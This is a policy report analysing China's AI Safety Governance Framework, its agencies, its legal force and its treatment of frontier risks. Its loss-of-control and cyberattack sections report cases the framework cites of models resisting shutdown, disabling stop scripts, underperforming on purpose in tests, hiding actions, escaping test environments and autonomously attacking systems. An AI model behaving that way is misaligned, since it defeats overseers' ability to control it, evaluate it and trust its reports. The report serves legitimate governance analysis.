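# China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the Regulation of Frontier Model Capabilities

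## Who makes AI rules in China, and what a rule on capability would contain

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and suggests measures against them. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), dates the release of version 3.0 to September 14, 2026. The principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) include working out shared norms on "catastrophic risks" and keeping AI under human control at all times.

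The framework is voluntary, but China also has binding rules on AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify control over politically sensitive content as the main force behind those rules. That leaves open whether any binding Chinese rule limits or tests the capabilities of the most powerful models, rather than their output.

### One word for safety and security

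The framework's Chinese title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which can be correctly translated as either "safety" or "security". In English, safety is about preventing harm in general, as in aviation or nuclear engineering, while security usually implies an attacker, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). TC260 chose "safety" for its own English title, but China Daily (2024) called version 1.0 a framework on "artificial intelligence security" when it reported the launch.

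The framework uses the word *anquan* broadly. Version 3.0's list of *anquan* risks includes models that hide their real abilities from evaluators, which an English-speaking safety researcher would immediately recognise as a risk. It also includes made-up answers, careless handling of personal data, and foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips.

*Anquan* also has a political sense. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a glossary of Chinese political terms, explains that the primary goal of the official concept of "comprehensive national security" is to protect Communist Party rule. This political sense extends to AI regulation. China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection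 of Rights*. CSET translated the title of a later draft national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, but the translators' note describes the standard's main purpose as keeping AI systems from producing content the Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

Observers disagree about how far the official meaning of *anquan* has moved. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville warned Western researchers, including Matt Sheehan, against assuming that Chinese officials now share their worries about catastrophe. Colville pointed to 17 Chinese AI companies that had signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024. Ten of them had also contributed to the final version of the content standard, which puts violations of core socialist values at the top of its list of 31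 risks. This is good evidence about the standard but weaker evidence about the framework, because version 2.0 of the framework, which has passages on weapons of mass destruction and loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system), came out about seven weeks after Colville's article. It is therefore sensible to judge each document by what it covers and infer nothing from the word *anquan* in its title.

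### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over AI companies. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes it as the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI regulations. The CAC has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It also runs the filing procedure, in which providers submit their models before offering them to the public.

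The CAC is as much a Party organ as a state one. It serves as the office of the Party's commission on cyberspace, whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi Jinping's chief of staff. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) notes that the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. As might be expected of an agency with these ties, the CAC has treated chatbots mainly as a new kind of publisher. But Sheehan reports that its concerns have widened over roughly the past two years to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

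TC260 works under the CAC and writes the technical standards that fill in the details of the CAC's regulations. Experts from companies, universities and state laboratories help draft them, and Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of version 2.0 of the framework. TC260 now has a working group for AI safety and security, and Sheehan expects it to become an important forum for official thinking about the most advanced models.

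The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees AI in industry. It co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, and its research institutes do much of the testing and certification. It also issues its own rules, such as the measures on ethics review for AI research that it published with nine other institutions in April 2026 (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China). Standards are a large part of its work. In August 2026, an MIIT official said China had nearly 200 key AI standards (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026).

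After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group for the purpose, but could not confirm it. Since mid-2023, the NDRC has publicly been listed second among the signatories of the key regulations. Sheehan also heard that the NDRC oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's nearest counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions. Several of its members test models, but according to the Asia Society briefing, the network itself does not.

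The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. In September 2026, its minister, Chen Yixin, called for quickly building a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

None of the five is responsible for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous. The Asia Society briefing finds that no single Chinese body both specialises in evaluating the risks of the most advanced models and has authority over all the fields those risks affect. It describes a similar problem in the United States, where testing expertise and regulatory authority are held by different agencies.

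### The ladder of instruments

Chinese authorities issue AI rules in several legal forms, and whether a company must follow a rule depends on its form. The table lists these forms from most to least binding.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, and above all the forms below | No general AI statute; the Cybersecurity Law applies |
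| Departmental measures | A ministry, or an agency such as the CAC | Binding, within limits set by higher law | The 2023 measures on generative AI services |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding on technical requirements | The 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The State Council's standards authority | Voluntary on paper | The 2025 security requirements for generative AI services |
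| Guidance document | Bodies such as TC260 | None of its own | The framework |

As of early November 2026, China had no national statute devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reports on the government's plan to speed up work on a comprehensive one. China therefore regulates AI mostly through departmental measures, such as those on generative AI, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* dates to August 15, 2023.

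The law limits what such measures can require. Under Article 91 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, a department may add to anyone's obligations only if a statute, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council (China's cabinet), gives it grounds to do so. A CAC rule requiring developers to hold back a dangerous model would need one of these as its legal basis.

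The National People's Congress's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) reserves mandatory national standards for technical requirements that protect things like health, life, property and national security, or that meet the basic needs of economic and social management. A requirement to test models for the ability to cause mass harm would seem to fit. Companies may not sell or provide products that fail a mandatory standard, and those that do face civil liability, a mark on their credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution.

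Although the state only "encourages" companies to adopt recommended standards, regulators frequently use them as the benchmark for compliance with binding laws, as China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* explains. The Standardization Law also requires companies to announce which standards they follow, and makes them liable if their products fall short of those standards.

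The framework ranks below even these. The CAC's announcement of version 2.0, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document" of the standards committee, a category that the Standardization Law does not list among its types of standard. Chinese commentators describe version 3.0 in the same way. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng agreed that it was not compulsory but said regulators could measure a company against it. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute, NIST, but expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding standards much faster. Until that happens, a developer can disregard the framework without breaking any law, though doing so might displease its regulator.

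### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and an example

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The developer may still keep the training data private, according to the glossary in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable damage, for example from weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control.

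Content risk is the risk that a model produces illegal, false, biased or politically forbidden output. For example, a Chinese chatbot asked how Taiwan became a democracy might reply with a plain history of the island's elections. The sample test questions that China Media Project examined treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity, so this answer would probably fail. An inspector can see the failure by reading the answer, and the developer can correct it with a filter or more training.

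Suppose a second model, given ordinary hacking tools, can break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. It may still answer every political question as the regulator would like, so reading its answers will not reveal this skill. Testers have to have it attack a simulated network and see how far it gets. A test of what harm a model could do or help with is called a dangerous-capability test.

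Refusals make it harder to distinguish what a model is able to do from what it is willing to do. If a tester asks the second model to attack the hospital and it declines, the tester learns that it is unwilling when asked in those words, but not whether it is able. This distinction matters a great deal for open-weight models because users can train the refusal away. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users may remove the safety mechanisms of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy afterwards.

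### Five questions for a rule on capability

A rule can mention catastrophic risk or require a "safety assessment" without regulating dangerous capabilities. The following questions are meant to identify such rules. They are this report's own and do not come from any Chinese or foreign law.

1. What brings a model under the rule? It could be the amount of computing power used in training, a score on some test, or an offer of the model to the public. A rule that starts with the public offer misses a model that a company uses only in-house.
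2. What must the developer or the regulator test? A rule on capability calls for tests of what a model can do, such as breaking into networks or helping to make a pathogen. A check on the wording of its answers is not enough.
3. What result counts as too dangerous? This is the capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Without one, a developer can run the test, write up an alarming result and release the model anyway.
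4. What must then happen? The developer might have to add safeguards, delay the release or keep the weights private. For an open-weight model any such duty has to apply before release, since no one can recall the copies.
5. Who must learn of the result, and who enforces the rule? A developer that reports only to itself has a policy. A rule needs someone outside the company with the power to check and to punish.

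The questions help establish whether a rule covers capability at all, not whether it is wise, and a rule may meet some of them and not others. For example, under the US executive order of June 2026, national security agencies will use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the Asia Society briefing. The order therefore has a test and a threshold, although the public cannot see where the threshold lies. The consequences of crossing it are much weaker, because the government only encourages developers of covered models to give it access up to 30 days before release, and they are free to decline.

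## The risks the framework names, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The framework's list of risks changed considerably in two years. In 2024, the last entry covered loss of control in one sentence about the future. By 2026, TC260 had grouped models that deceive their testers with models that make things up.

### Three versions in two years

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on September 9, 2024. Its stated purpose was to implement the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. On September 15, 2025, TC260 released version 2.0 with CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, which also works under the CAC. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in other bodies, including, according to Xinhua, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre.

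TC260 launched versions 2.0 and 3.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. Sheehan and Singer took the timing of version 2.0's launch as one sign that it was meant mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though it had an official English translation. Version 3.0 fits the same pattern, as TC260 presented it at the week's opening ceremony and the second half of the document is in English.

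TC260 said it revised the framework both times because the technology had changed. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that in the preface to version 2.0, TC260 called recent breakthroughs "beyond expectation" and cited powerful reasoning models and small, capable open models that made AI much easier to deploy. A year later, the main reason was agents. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 wrote that AI was moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks" and that security risks were spreading from cyberspace into the physical world.

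The table picks out the passages closest to catastrophic risk. Each column gives what stands out in that version, not everything in it.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | Inherent, application and derivative | The same three, with separate headings for agents, robots and cybersecurity |
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | The same scenario, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Models that resist shutdown or hide abilities in tests; AI that speeds up its own improvement |
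| Weapons and cyberattack | Non-experts could make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons; cyber weapons | How weapons knowledge gets into models, and who might use it | Attackers could build autonomous cyber weapons; agents could start attacks themselves |
| Governing principles | No mention of loss of control or human survival | A new principle on preventing loss of control | Human control "at all times"; a promise to study shared norms on catastrophic risks |

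### Where the risks come from

Version 3.0 sorts risks into three classes by their source. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, and application risks come from people misusing it, by accident or on purpose. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also puts the possibility of AI escaping human control in this class.

The 17 inherent risks fall under four headings (models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure). The first is hallucination, when a model presents invented material as fact. Later entries include biased algorithms, attackers tampering with training data, and models getting worse because developers trained them on poor synthetic (machine-generated) data.

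The framework's entry on users removing the safety mechanisms of open models also lists drawbacks of closed ones. The vendor designs the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. For dangerous capabilities, the problem with open models is much more serious, because a vendor that discovers its closed model can help with an attack can still change or withdraw it.

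TC260 added the dangers of open models to the framework gradually. Version 1.0's entry on reused models covered security flaws that pass from a foundation model to the products built on it. Version 2.0 repeated this concern and added that open-source foundation models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

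Version 3.0 gives the most space to application risks, starting with those from agents. An agent might have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its instructions, or use a tool that an attacker has taken over. If it keeps a long-term memory, someone could plant false information there so that it makes bad decisions later. Robots and other AI systems with bodies come next. TC260 describes how a software hallucination could cause an injury in surgery or on a production line, and how one faulty machine in a warehouse or a group of drones could cause the others to fail.

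Law professor Wen Yuheng considers this attention to agents and robots the main change in version 3.0. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen explains that the internet projected real-world activity into a virtual space, whereas agents act in that space and change things outside it.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from the European standards expert seconded to China, dates the class of derivative risks to version 2.0. The class covered falling demand for labour, data centres' use of electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots. It also covered the risk that reliance on AI would weaken people's ability to learn and do research for themselves. Testing a single model would not settle these concerns.

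### How much of the list is about catastrophe

Only two of the 26 entries in version 1.0 clearly describe catastrophic risks, one on weapons and one on AI that becomes uncontrollable. A third, on cyberattacks, could count if the attacks were large enough. The others include discrimination, leaks of personal data, office staff typing secrets into a chatbot, and "information cocoons", in which a service shows people only what suits their existing interests.

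Content risk is far more prominent. The first application risk in version 1.0 is "information and content safety", which covers false information, bias and threats to "ideological security". Two more entries cover information cocoons and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", which includes fake news and interference in other countries' affairs. Version 2.0's additions on weapons and loss of control were also part of a mixed list of nearly thirty risks, by Sheehan and Singer's count.

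In version 3.0, at least seven of the 17 inherent risks are wholly or partly about output that is false, biased or illegal. They include hallucinations, unsuitable training data and incorrect statements about individuals. Only one inherent risk is about models that work against the people running them. The derivative class, where TC260 places escape from human control, takes up about three pages of the English text, compared with six for inherent risks and ten for application risks.

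Counting entries and pages is a crude way to measure concern, though, because TC260 does not rank the entries, and one on mislabelled data counts as much as one on deceptive models. The layout of version 3.0 suggests rather more interest in dangerous behaviour than the count does. The first two boxes, which illustrate risks with real cases, are about models acting against their operators' wishes and AI carrying out cyberattacks by itself. An appendix on managing the risks of agents runs to about 14 pages in English.

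Officials who worked on the text may still have more ordinary problems in mind. Wang Zhiwei is a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped draft version 3.0. When CCTV News asked about gaps in current testing, Wang mentioned contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrails bear on dangerous capabilities, but guardrail tests measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, which does not establish whether it is able to fulfil them.

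### Loss of control: from a future scenario to reported behaviour

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), covers more than the danger that most worries AI safety researchers. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, finds that Chinese literature has no established definition of the word as applied to AI. It distinguishes a first sense, in which a thing no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes, from a second, in which people can no longer operate and manage it. A delivery robot that drives into a wall is out of control in the first sense, even if its owner can still switch it off.

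TC260 uses "loss of control" in both senses. In version 1.0, an entry on AI in finance, energy and transport lists it as a possible result of improper use or an outside attack. In version 3.0, it can refer to a single robot that malfunctions and disrupts the group. Counting uses of the term would therefore exaggerate official worry about AI that no one can stop. The passages in which AI acts against the people in charge of it are a better guide to that worry.

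The 2024 passage appears under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. TC260 lists five things AI might do in the future: acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. The official English text calls this "a risk", while *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says more cautiously that such a future could not be ruled out. The passage does not explain how AI would get from one step to the next or how anyone would notice.

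In 2025, TC260 kept this scenario but added an earlier step, in which AI might go through a sudden "leap" in intelligence, larger than anyone expected, before it starts acquiring resources and copying itself. The addition matters because test results from the previous model may be of little use after a sudden jump, whereas gradual growth lets a developer test each new model and add safeguards as needed.

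Version 2.0 also addressed loss of control, previously only a listed risk, in its governing principles. TC260 added a fifth principle, on trusted application and preventing loss of control, to version 1.0's four on inclusiveness, agility, coordination and openness. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote a commentary on the new version, said the principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. A new appendix on trustworthy AI supported the principle by calling for ultimate human control.

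In 2026, TC260 added "behaviour deviating from expectations" to its list of models' inherent risks, which also includes hallucinations. The entry covers models breaking rules to complete a task, obtaining system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding their real abilities or refusing a user's instructions.

The 2024 scenario already included acquiring outside resources, as something future AI might do on the way to becoming self-aware and seeking power. In the 2026 entry, the model acquires them to finish its work. This is more worrying in one respect, because a model with an ordinary task and too few limits could behave this way without being conscious or wanting power.

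The accompanying box describes cases without naming any model or company. Some models kept working after being ordered to shut down, and changed or disabled the script meant to stop them. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some also broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 attributes the cases to industry reports, so they are evidence of what it takes seriously rather than of what it has found in its own tests.

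TC260 concludes from these cases that such behaviour calls into question whether safety evaluations are valid. If a regulator barred the release of any model that scored above a certain level in hacking, a model that noticed the test and underperformed would pass. Any rule based on dangerous-capability tests has this weakness, and TC260 is evidently aware of it.

The preface to version 3.0 says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to improve AI and so speeds up its own progress. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and says the question deserves "attention and vigilance". This goes further than version 2.0, which described the leap in intelligence as something that might happen one day, because TC260 now treats the acceleration as visible and only its outcome as uncertain.

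The fifth principle also changed. It now begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control, which TC260 describes as a prominent risk, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It ends with the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times. The Straits Times reports that Xi Jinping had said in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, that AI should "always remain under human control". His use of nearly the same words gives the aim more political weight than a standards committee could, although it remains very general.

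### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

The framework has covered weapons misuse since version 1.0, in an entry on "dual-use" items and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same concern leads developers elsewhere to test whether a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, beyond what the novice could already do.

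Version 2.0 explained that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents while preparing an answer, and can add what they find to what they learned in training. According to the passage Jiang quotes, extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to acquire the know-how and even to produce and use the weapons, which would undermine existing arms controls.

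Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably take in dual-use knowledge during training. They also count weapons misuse among the risks that show how far version 2.0 had moved on, but version 1.0 already named the weapons, mentioned non-experts and advised developers to keep sensitive data about the weapons out of training. Version 2.0 added a clearer explanation and a more specific idea of who the users might be.

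The heading of the 2025 passage refers to "loss of control" over weapons knowledge and capabilities. This is another use of the term, meaning that the authorities lose control of dangerous knowledge, even if the AI system does exactly what its user asks. A model that accurately answers a terrorist's questions is still under control in the technical sense, because the terrorist controls it.

Chinese commentary on version 3.0 has focused on agents, robots and cyberattacks, but that is not evidence that TC260 has dropped its concern about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

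### Cyberattacks with and without an attacker

Hacking has gained more prominence in the framework than any other dangerous capability. In 2024, TC260 described AI as a tool that human attackers could use to find weaknesses in software, guess passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails. The entry on dual-use technologies also mentioned cyber weapons that attackers could use to find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically across a wide range of targets.

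Version 3.0 gives the impact of AI on cybersecurity its own heading. The first entry is about the spread of attack skills. TC260 expects that people will be able to carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in everyday language, and even to build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. The second is that conventional defences, which look for known patterns and follow fixed rules, may fail altogether against attacks that adapt.

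TC260 adds that AI is developing unevenly and that this upsets the balance of power in cyberspace. The entry names no country, but The Straits Times reports that the day before the release, state security minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. So some of the official interest in dangerous capabilities is about what foreign models could do to China. That concern could lead China to improve its defences without limiting its own models.

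The third entry applies to models from any country, because it needs no human attacker. An agent with a legitimate goal may overstep its rules, form the intention to attack and carry out the attack itself. For instance, an agent sent to collect a report from another company's server might find the server password-protected and decide to break in. The user never asked for an attack and might learn of it only afterwards. TC260 writes that in severe cases this could cause a large-scale security incident without warning.

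The second box in version 3.0 supports this with research and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks on their own and got past the limits of their test environments. TC260 says the danger grows when developers let agents use networks, access files and run programs without adequate isolation and monitoring. Faulty reasoning can then lead directly to action.

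Of the risks in the framework, autonomous attacks most clearly depend on what a model can do. A chatbot with no hacking skill might misunderstand its task just as badly and harm no one. Yet the entry for this risk sets no capability threshold.

### The words "catastrophic risk"

Version 1.0 begins with general aims, including protecting national sovereignty and the legitimate rights of citizens. Its first principle promises timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding principle in version 3.0 adds risks to "human survival and development". Judging by the current text, TC260 appears to see AI safety as more than a matter of social order.

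In the opening statement of aims in version 3.0, TC260 promises to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic risk. It does not say whose consensus, but the fourth principle calls for a global governance framework with broad agreement and gives a role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed. This suggests that the promise concerns diplomacy at least as much as domestic regulation.

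The wording commits TC260 only to studying norms, not to adopting them, and any norms it adopted need not be binding. The governing principles do not define catastrophic risk or set a deadline for the work. The sentence that contains the promise also makes the innovative development of AI the "first priority", as version 1.0 did in similar terms two years earlier.

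## What the framework asks developers to do

Xinhua describes the framework's core logic as classifying risks, responding with technical measures and adding wider governance. Version 3.0 lists three classes of risk, then gives technical countermeasures for each class, followed by governance measures such as regulatory sandboxes. The last chapter gives guidance on four stages: developing a model, building and deploying an application, running it, and using it.

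In version 1.0, TC260 addressed its guidance to groups such as developers, service providers and users. According to SESEC, version 2.0 organised the guidance by stage instead, to leave fewer gaps. A company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot on it would now consult the guidance for several stages. The development-stage guidance also applies to a model before the public can use it, so the framework can in principle cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

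### How TC260 grades risk

The grade of a risk is supposed to determine how strong the response should be. In the second principle of version 3.0, TC260 bases the grade on the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of use. Version 2.0 used the same criteria and had five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 1.0 only proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and settings.

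Suppose a museum's audio guide and a power grid's control system use the same model. The control system should get a higher grade, because its mistakes could cut off a city's electricity. Grading by use makes sense for harms of this kind, and it spares the museum precautions it does not need. The law professor Wen Yuheng defended this approach to CCTV News as a "dynamic balance", in which safeguards become stricter or looser as the risk changes.

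The grading system works less well for catastrophic misuse, which may take only one user. If a company offers a model with advanced hacking skills to a few hundred office workers as a writing aid, the setting is harmless and the scale is small, so only the model's level of intelligence could raise the grade. Open-weight models pose a further problem because their developers cannot know the setting or the scale when they publish the weights.

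"Level of intelligence" could serve as a capability threshold if TC260 measured it with tests of hacking or biology. But the Chinese expression, *zhinenghua shuiping* (智能化水平), can also describe how automated a factory or car is. In that sense, a chatbot that gave expert advice on making a pathogen could have a low level of intelligence, since it only answers questions. The principle does not specify which meaning applies, and neither it nor SESEC's account of version 2.0 ties a grade to a test score or to the computing power used in training.

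The principle also does not specify who assigns the grade. Li Yangchun is a deputy director of a research institute at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0. Li told CCTV News that assessment would combine companies' self-evaluations, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. This suggests that a developer would grade its own model first and others could then correct the grade.

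National standards may fill in some of this. After releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited experts to help draft a standard on methods for classifying and grading AI applications, according to SESEC. The word "applications" in the standard's title suggests that grades will still depend mainly on how people use a model.

### Measures against weapons misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control

Some of TC260's most specific advice on dangerous capabilities is about weapons. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and calls for better tracing of how customers use AI systems, to prevent anyone from using them to make weapons of mass destruction.

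Filtering training data limits what a model learns, so it is one of the few measures in the framework that act directly on capability. But a model that never saw a dangerous paper in training might still look it up while answering. It could also work out some of the missing steps from ordinary chemistry or biology, which developers would want to keep in the data.

Tracing use is practical when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can connect a series of suspicious questions to an account, close the account and alert the authorities. With open-weight models, the developer never sees the questions, so protecting these models depends mostly on filtering.

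The advice on cyberattacks was much weaker. Version 1.0's two measures on "cyberspace risks" were to protect models from tampering and to make sure that systems handled personal information and important data lawfully in their outputs. Neither was about stopping people from using AI to attack others.

TC260 gave more useful advice under "real-world risks", where it recommended limiting a service to what its users need and removing features that people might abuse. This is easy enough for a customer service bot, which doesn't need to scan networks or run programs. A general-purpose model is harder to restrict, because programmers use the same skills to find and fix faults in their own software that attackers use to exploit them.

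Version 1.0 had no measure designed for loss of control. It classed this as an ethical risk and had only two measures for that whole group. The first was about preventing discrimination. The second called for effective emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other areas that directly affect public safety. Such controls might include an off switch for an AI system in a power station, but they would not help if a model copied itself out of a developer's laboratory.

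Later versions cover the problem in more depth. In version 3.0's box on autonomous cyberattacks, TC260 points to three layers of defence: limits on a model's behaviour, isolation of its working environment and real-time monitoring.

In the earlier example, an agent decides to break into another company's server. Training or fixed rules might stop it from choosing to attack. If they fail, isolation could keep it from reaching the server, and if that fails too, monitoring could alert a person in time to stop it. All three layers leave the model's hacking skill intact, so they protect only while someone keeps them in place. A user who downloads the model can run it without any of them.

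### Development, testing and open models

In version 3.0, TC260 says that a model may not properly absorb rules about safe behaviour if its developers do too little safety alignment, which means training it to follow those rules. Version 1.0 had already called for secure development standards and for suitable disclosure of what AI products can do, where they should be used and what risks they carry. Disclosing capabilities could help outsiders a great deal, but only if the developer has looked for dangerous ones.

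Li told CCTV News that testing should be continuous and based on realistic situations. Testers would adjust the content and scope of tests as the technology changed, and combine periodic assessments with emergency tests. This is sensible for frontier models, whose abilities can change considerably between versions. But it does not determine what the tests should look for, and the gaps in testing that Wang Zhiwei listed did not include dangerous capabilities.

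Version 3.0 includes rules of conduct for people who download open models. In its interview with Wen, CCTV News said the framework now spells out prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models, and described these as red lines. Such rules may deter a company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator, but they will probably not deter a criminal group, especially one outside China. They also apply only after the developer has published the weights.

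### Agents and human control

The longest of version 3.0's three appendices is a risk management framework for agents. Engineers already have partial remedies for the agent risks that TC260 lists. They can give an agent only the permissions it needs for the current task, check its plan before it acts, approve the tools it may call, and keep a record of what enters its memory.

The limit on permissions is probably the most important of these for catastrophic risk. An agent that can read a hospital's appointment list but cannot run programs has few ways to attack the hospital, however skilled it is. But the limit applies only to that deployment, and another company could give the same model far wider access. A framework for managing agents can therefore make individual products much safer without establishing whether the underlying model is safe to release.

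TC260 also addressed human control in a separate document, the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0, released on May 19, 2026. These guidelines cover the development, provision and use of AI applications. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that TC260 wants people to keep the ability to judge, supervise, intervene and correct at key stages. For example, an agent might prepare a bank transfer but wait for a person to approve it.

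Human approval works best when the person can see what the agent is doing and has time to think about it. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions an hour will either overwhelm its supervisor or have to make most of them alone. The concealment that TC260 describes in version 3.0 makes supervision harder, because a model that hides its actions can also mislead the person meant to correct it.

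Much of the May document covers more familiar concerns. TC260's official interpretation (2026) lists the core principles as benefiting humanity, serving society and promoting sustainable development. The guidelines warn users against depending on AI for emotional support and tell information services to guard against "cognitive degradation". They also encourage open access to models, tools and evaluation benchmarks, and better security for open-source projects. Like the framework, the guidelines are a reference document, so a developer that leaves people out of its key decisions does not break the law merely by going against the guidelines.

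### The regulatory sandbox

Version 3.0 refers to both regulatory and technical sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a new product under supervision, usually with some relief from the ordinary rules. A technical sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which developers run untrusted software. The first principle of version 3.0 favours regulatory sandboxes as a way to allow for and correct mistakes in new technology. The corresponding principle in version 1.0 did not mention them. Version 3.0's governance chapter also calls for sandboxes that are flexible, dynamic and controllable.

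The idea has support beyond TC260. According to the 凤凰网 (Phoenix) article *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), China's current Five-Year Plan proposes exploring sandboxes and "trigger-based" regulation. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, announced that the government would set up sandboxes for individual sectors and offer AI companies transition periods and guidance to make compliance easier.

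Fu, Chang and Su's *智能之治* (2026), a commentary on AI governance under the plan, recommends strict conditions for entering such trials, close monitoring and an orderly exit. Those conditions would suit a hospital that wants to test a diagnostic tool on a limited number of patients. If it makes mistakes, the regulator can stop the trial and the company can fix the tool.

Room for error is much less appropriate when one error could be catastrophic. If a sandbox let a company publish the weights of a dangerous model, ending the trial would not undo the release. But a sandbox could also give regulators access to a powerful model before its release, so they could test its hacking capabilities while the developer could still withhold it. Officials have presented sandboxes mainly as a way to support innovation, which is closer to the first use than the second. The division of sandboxes by sector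 suggests the same, because a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector.

### A yardstick without legal force

The framework is not mandatory, but Wen told CCTV News that companies might follow it because regulators can use it as a yardstick and consumers may trust companies more if they follow it voluntarily. The first is the stronger reason in China, where the agency that guides TC260 also decides which public AI services may go ahead.

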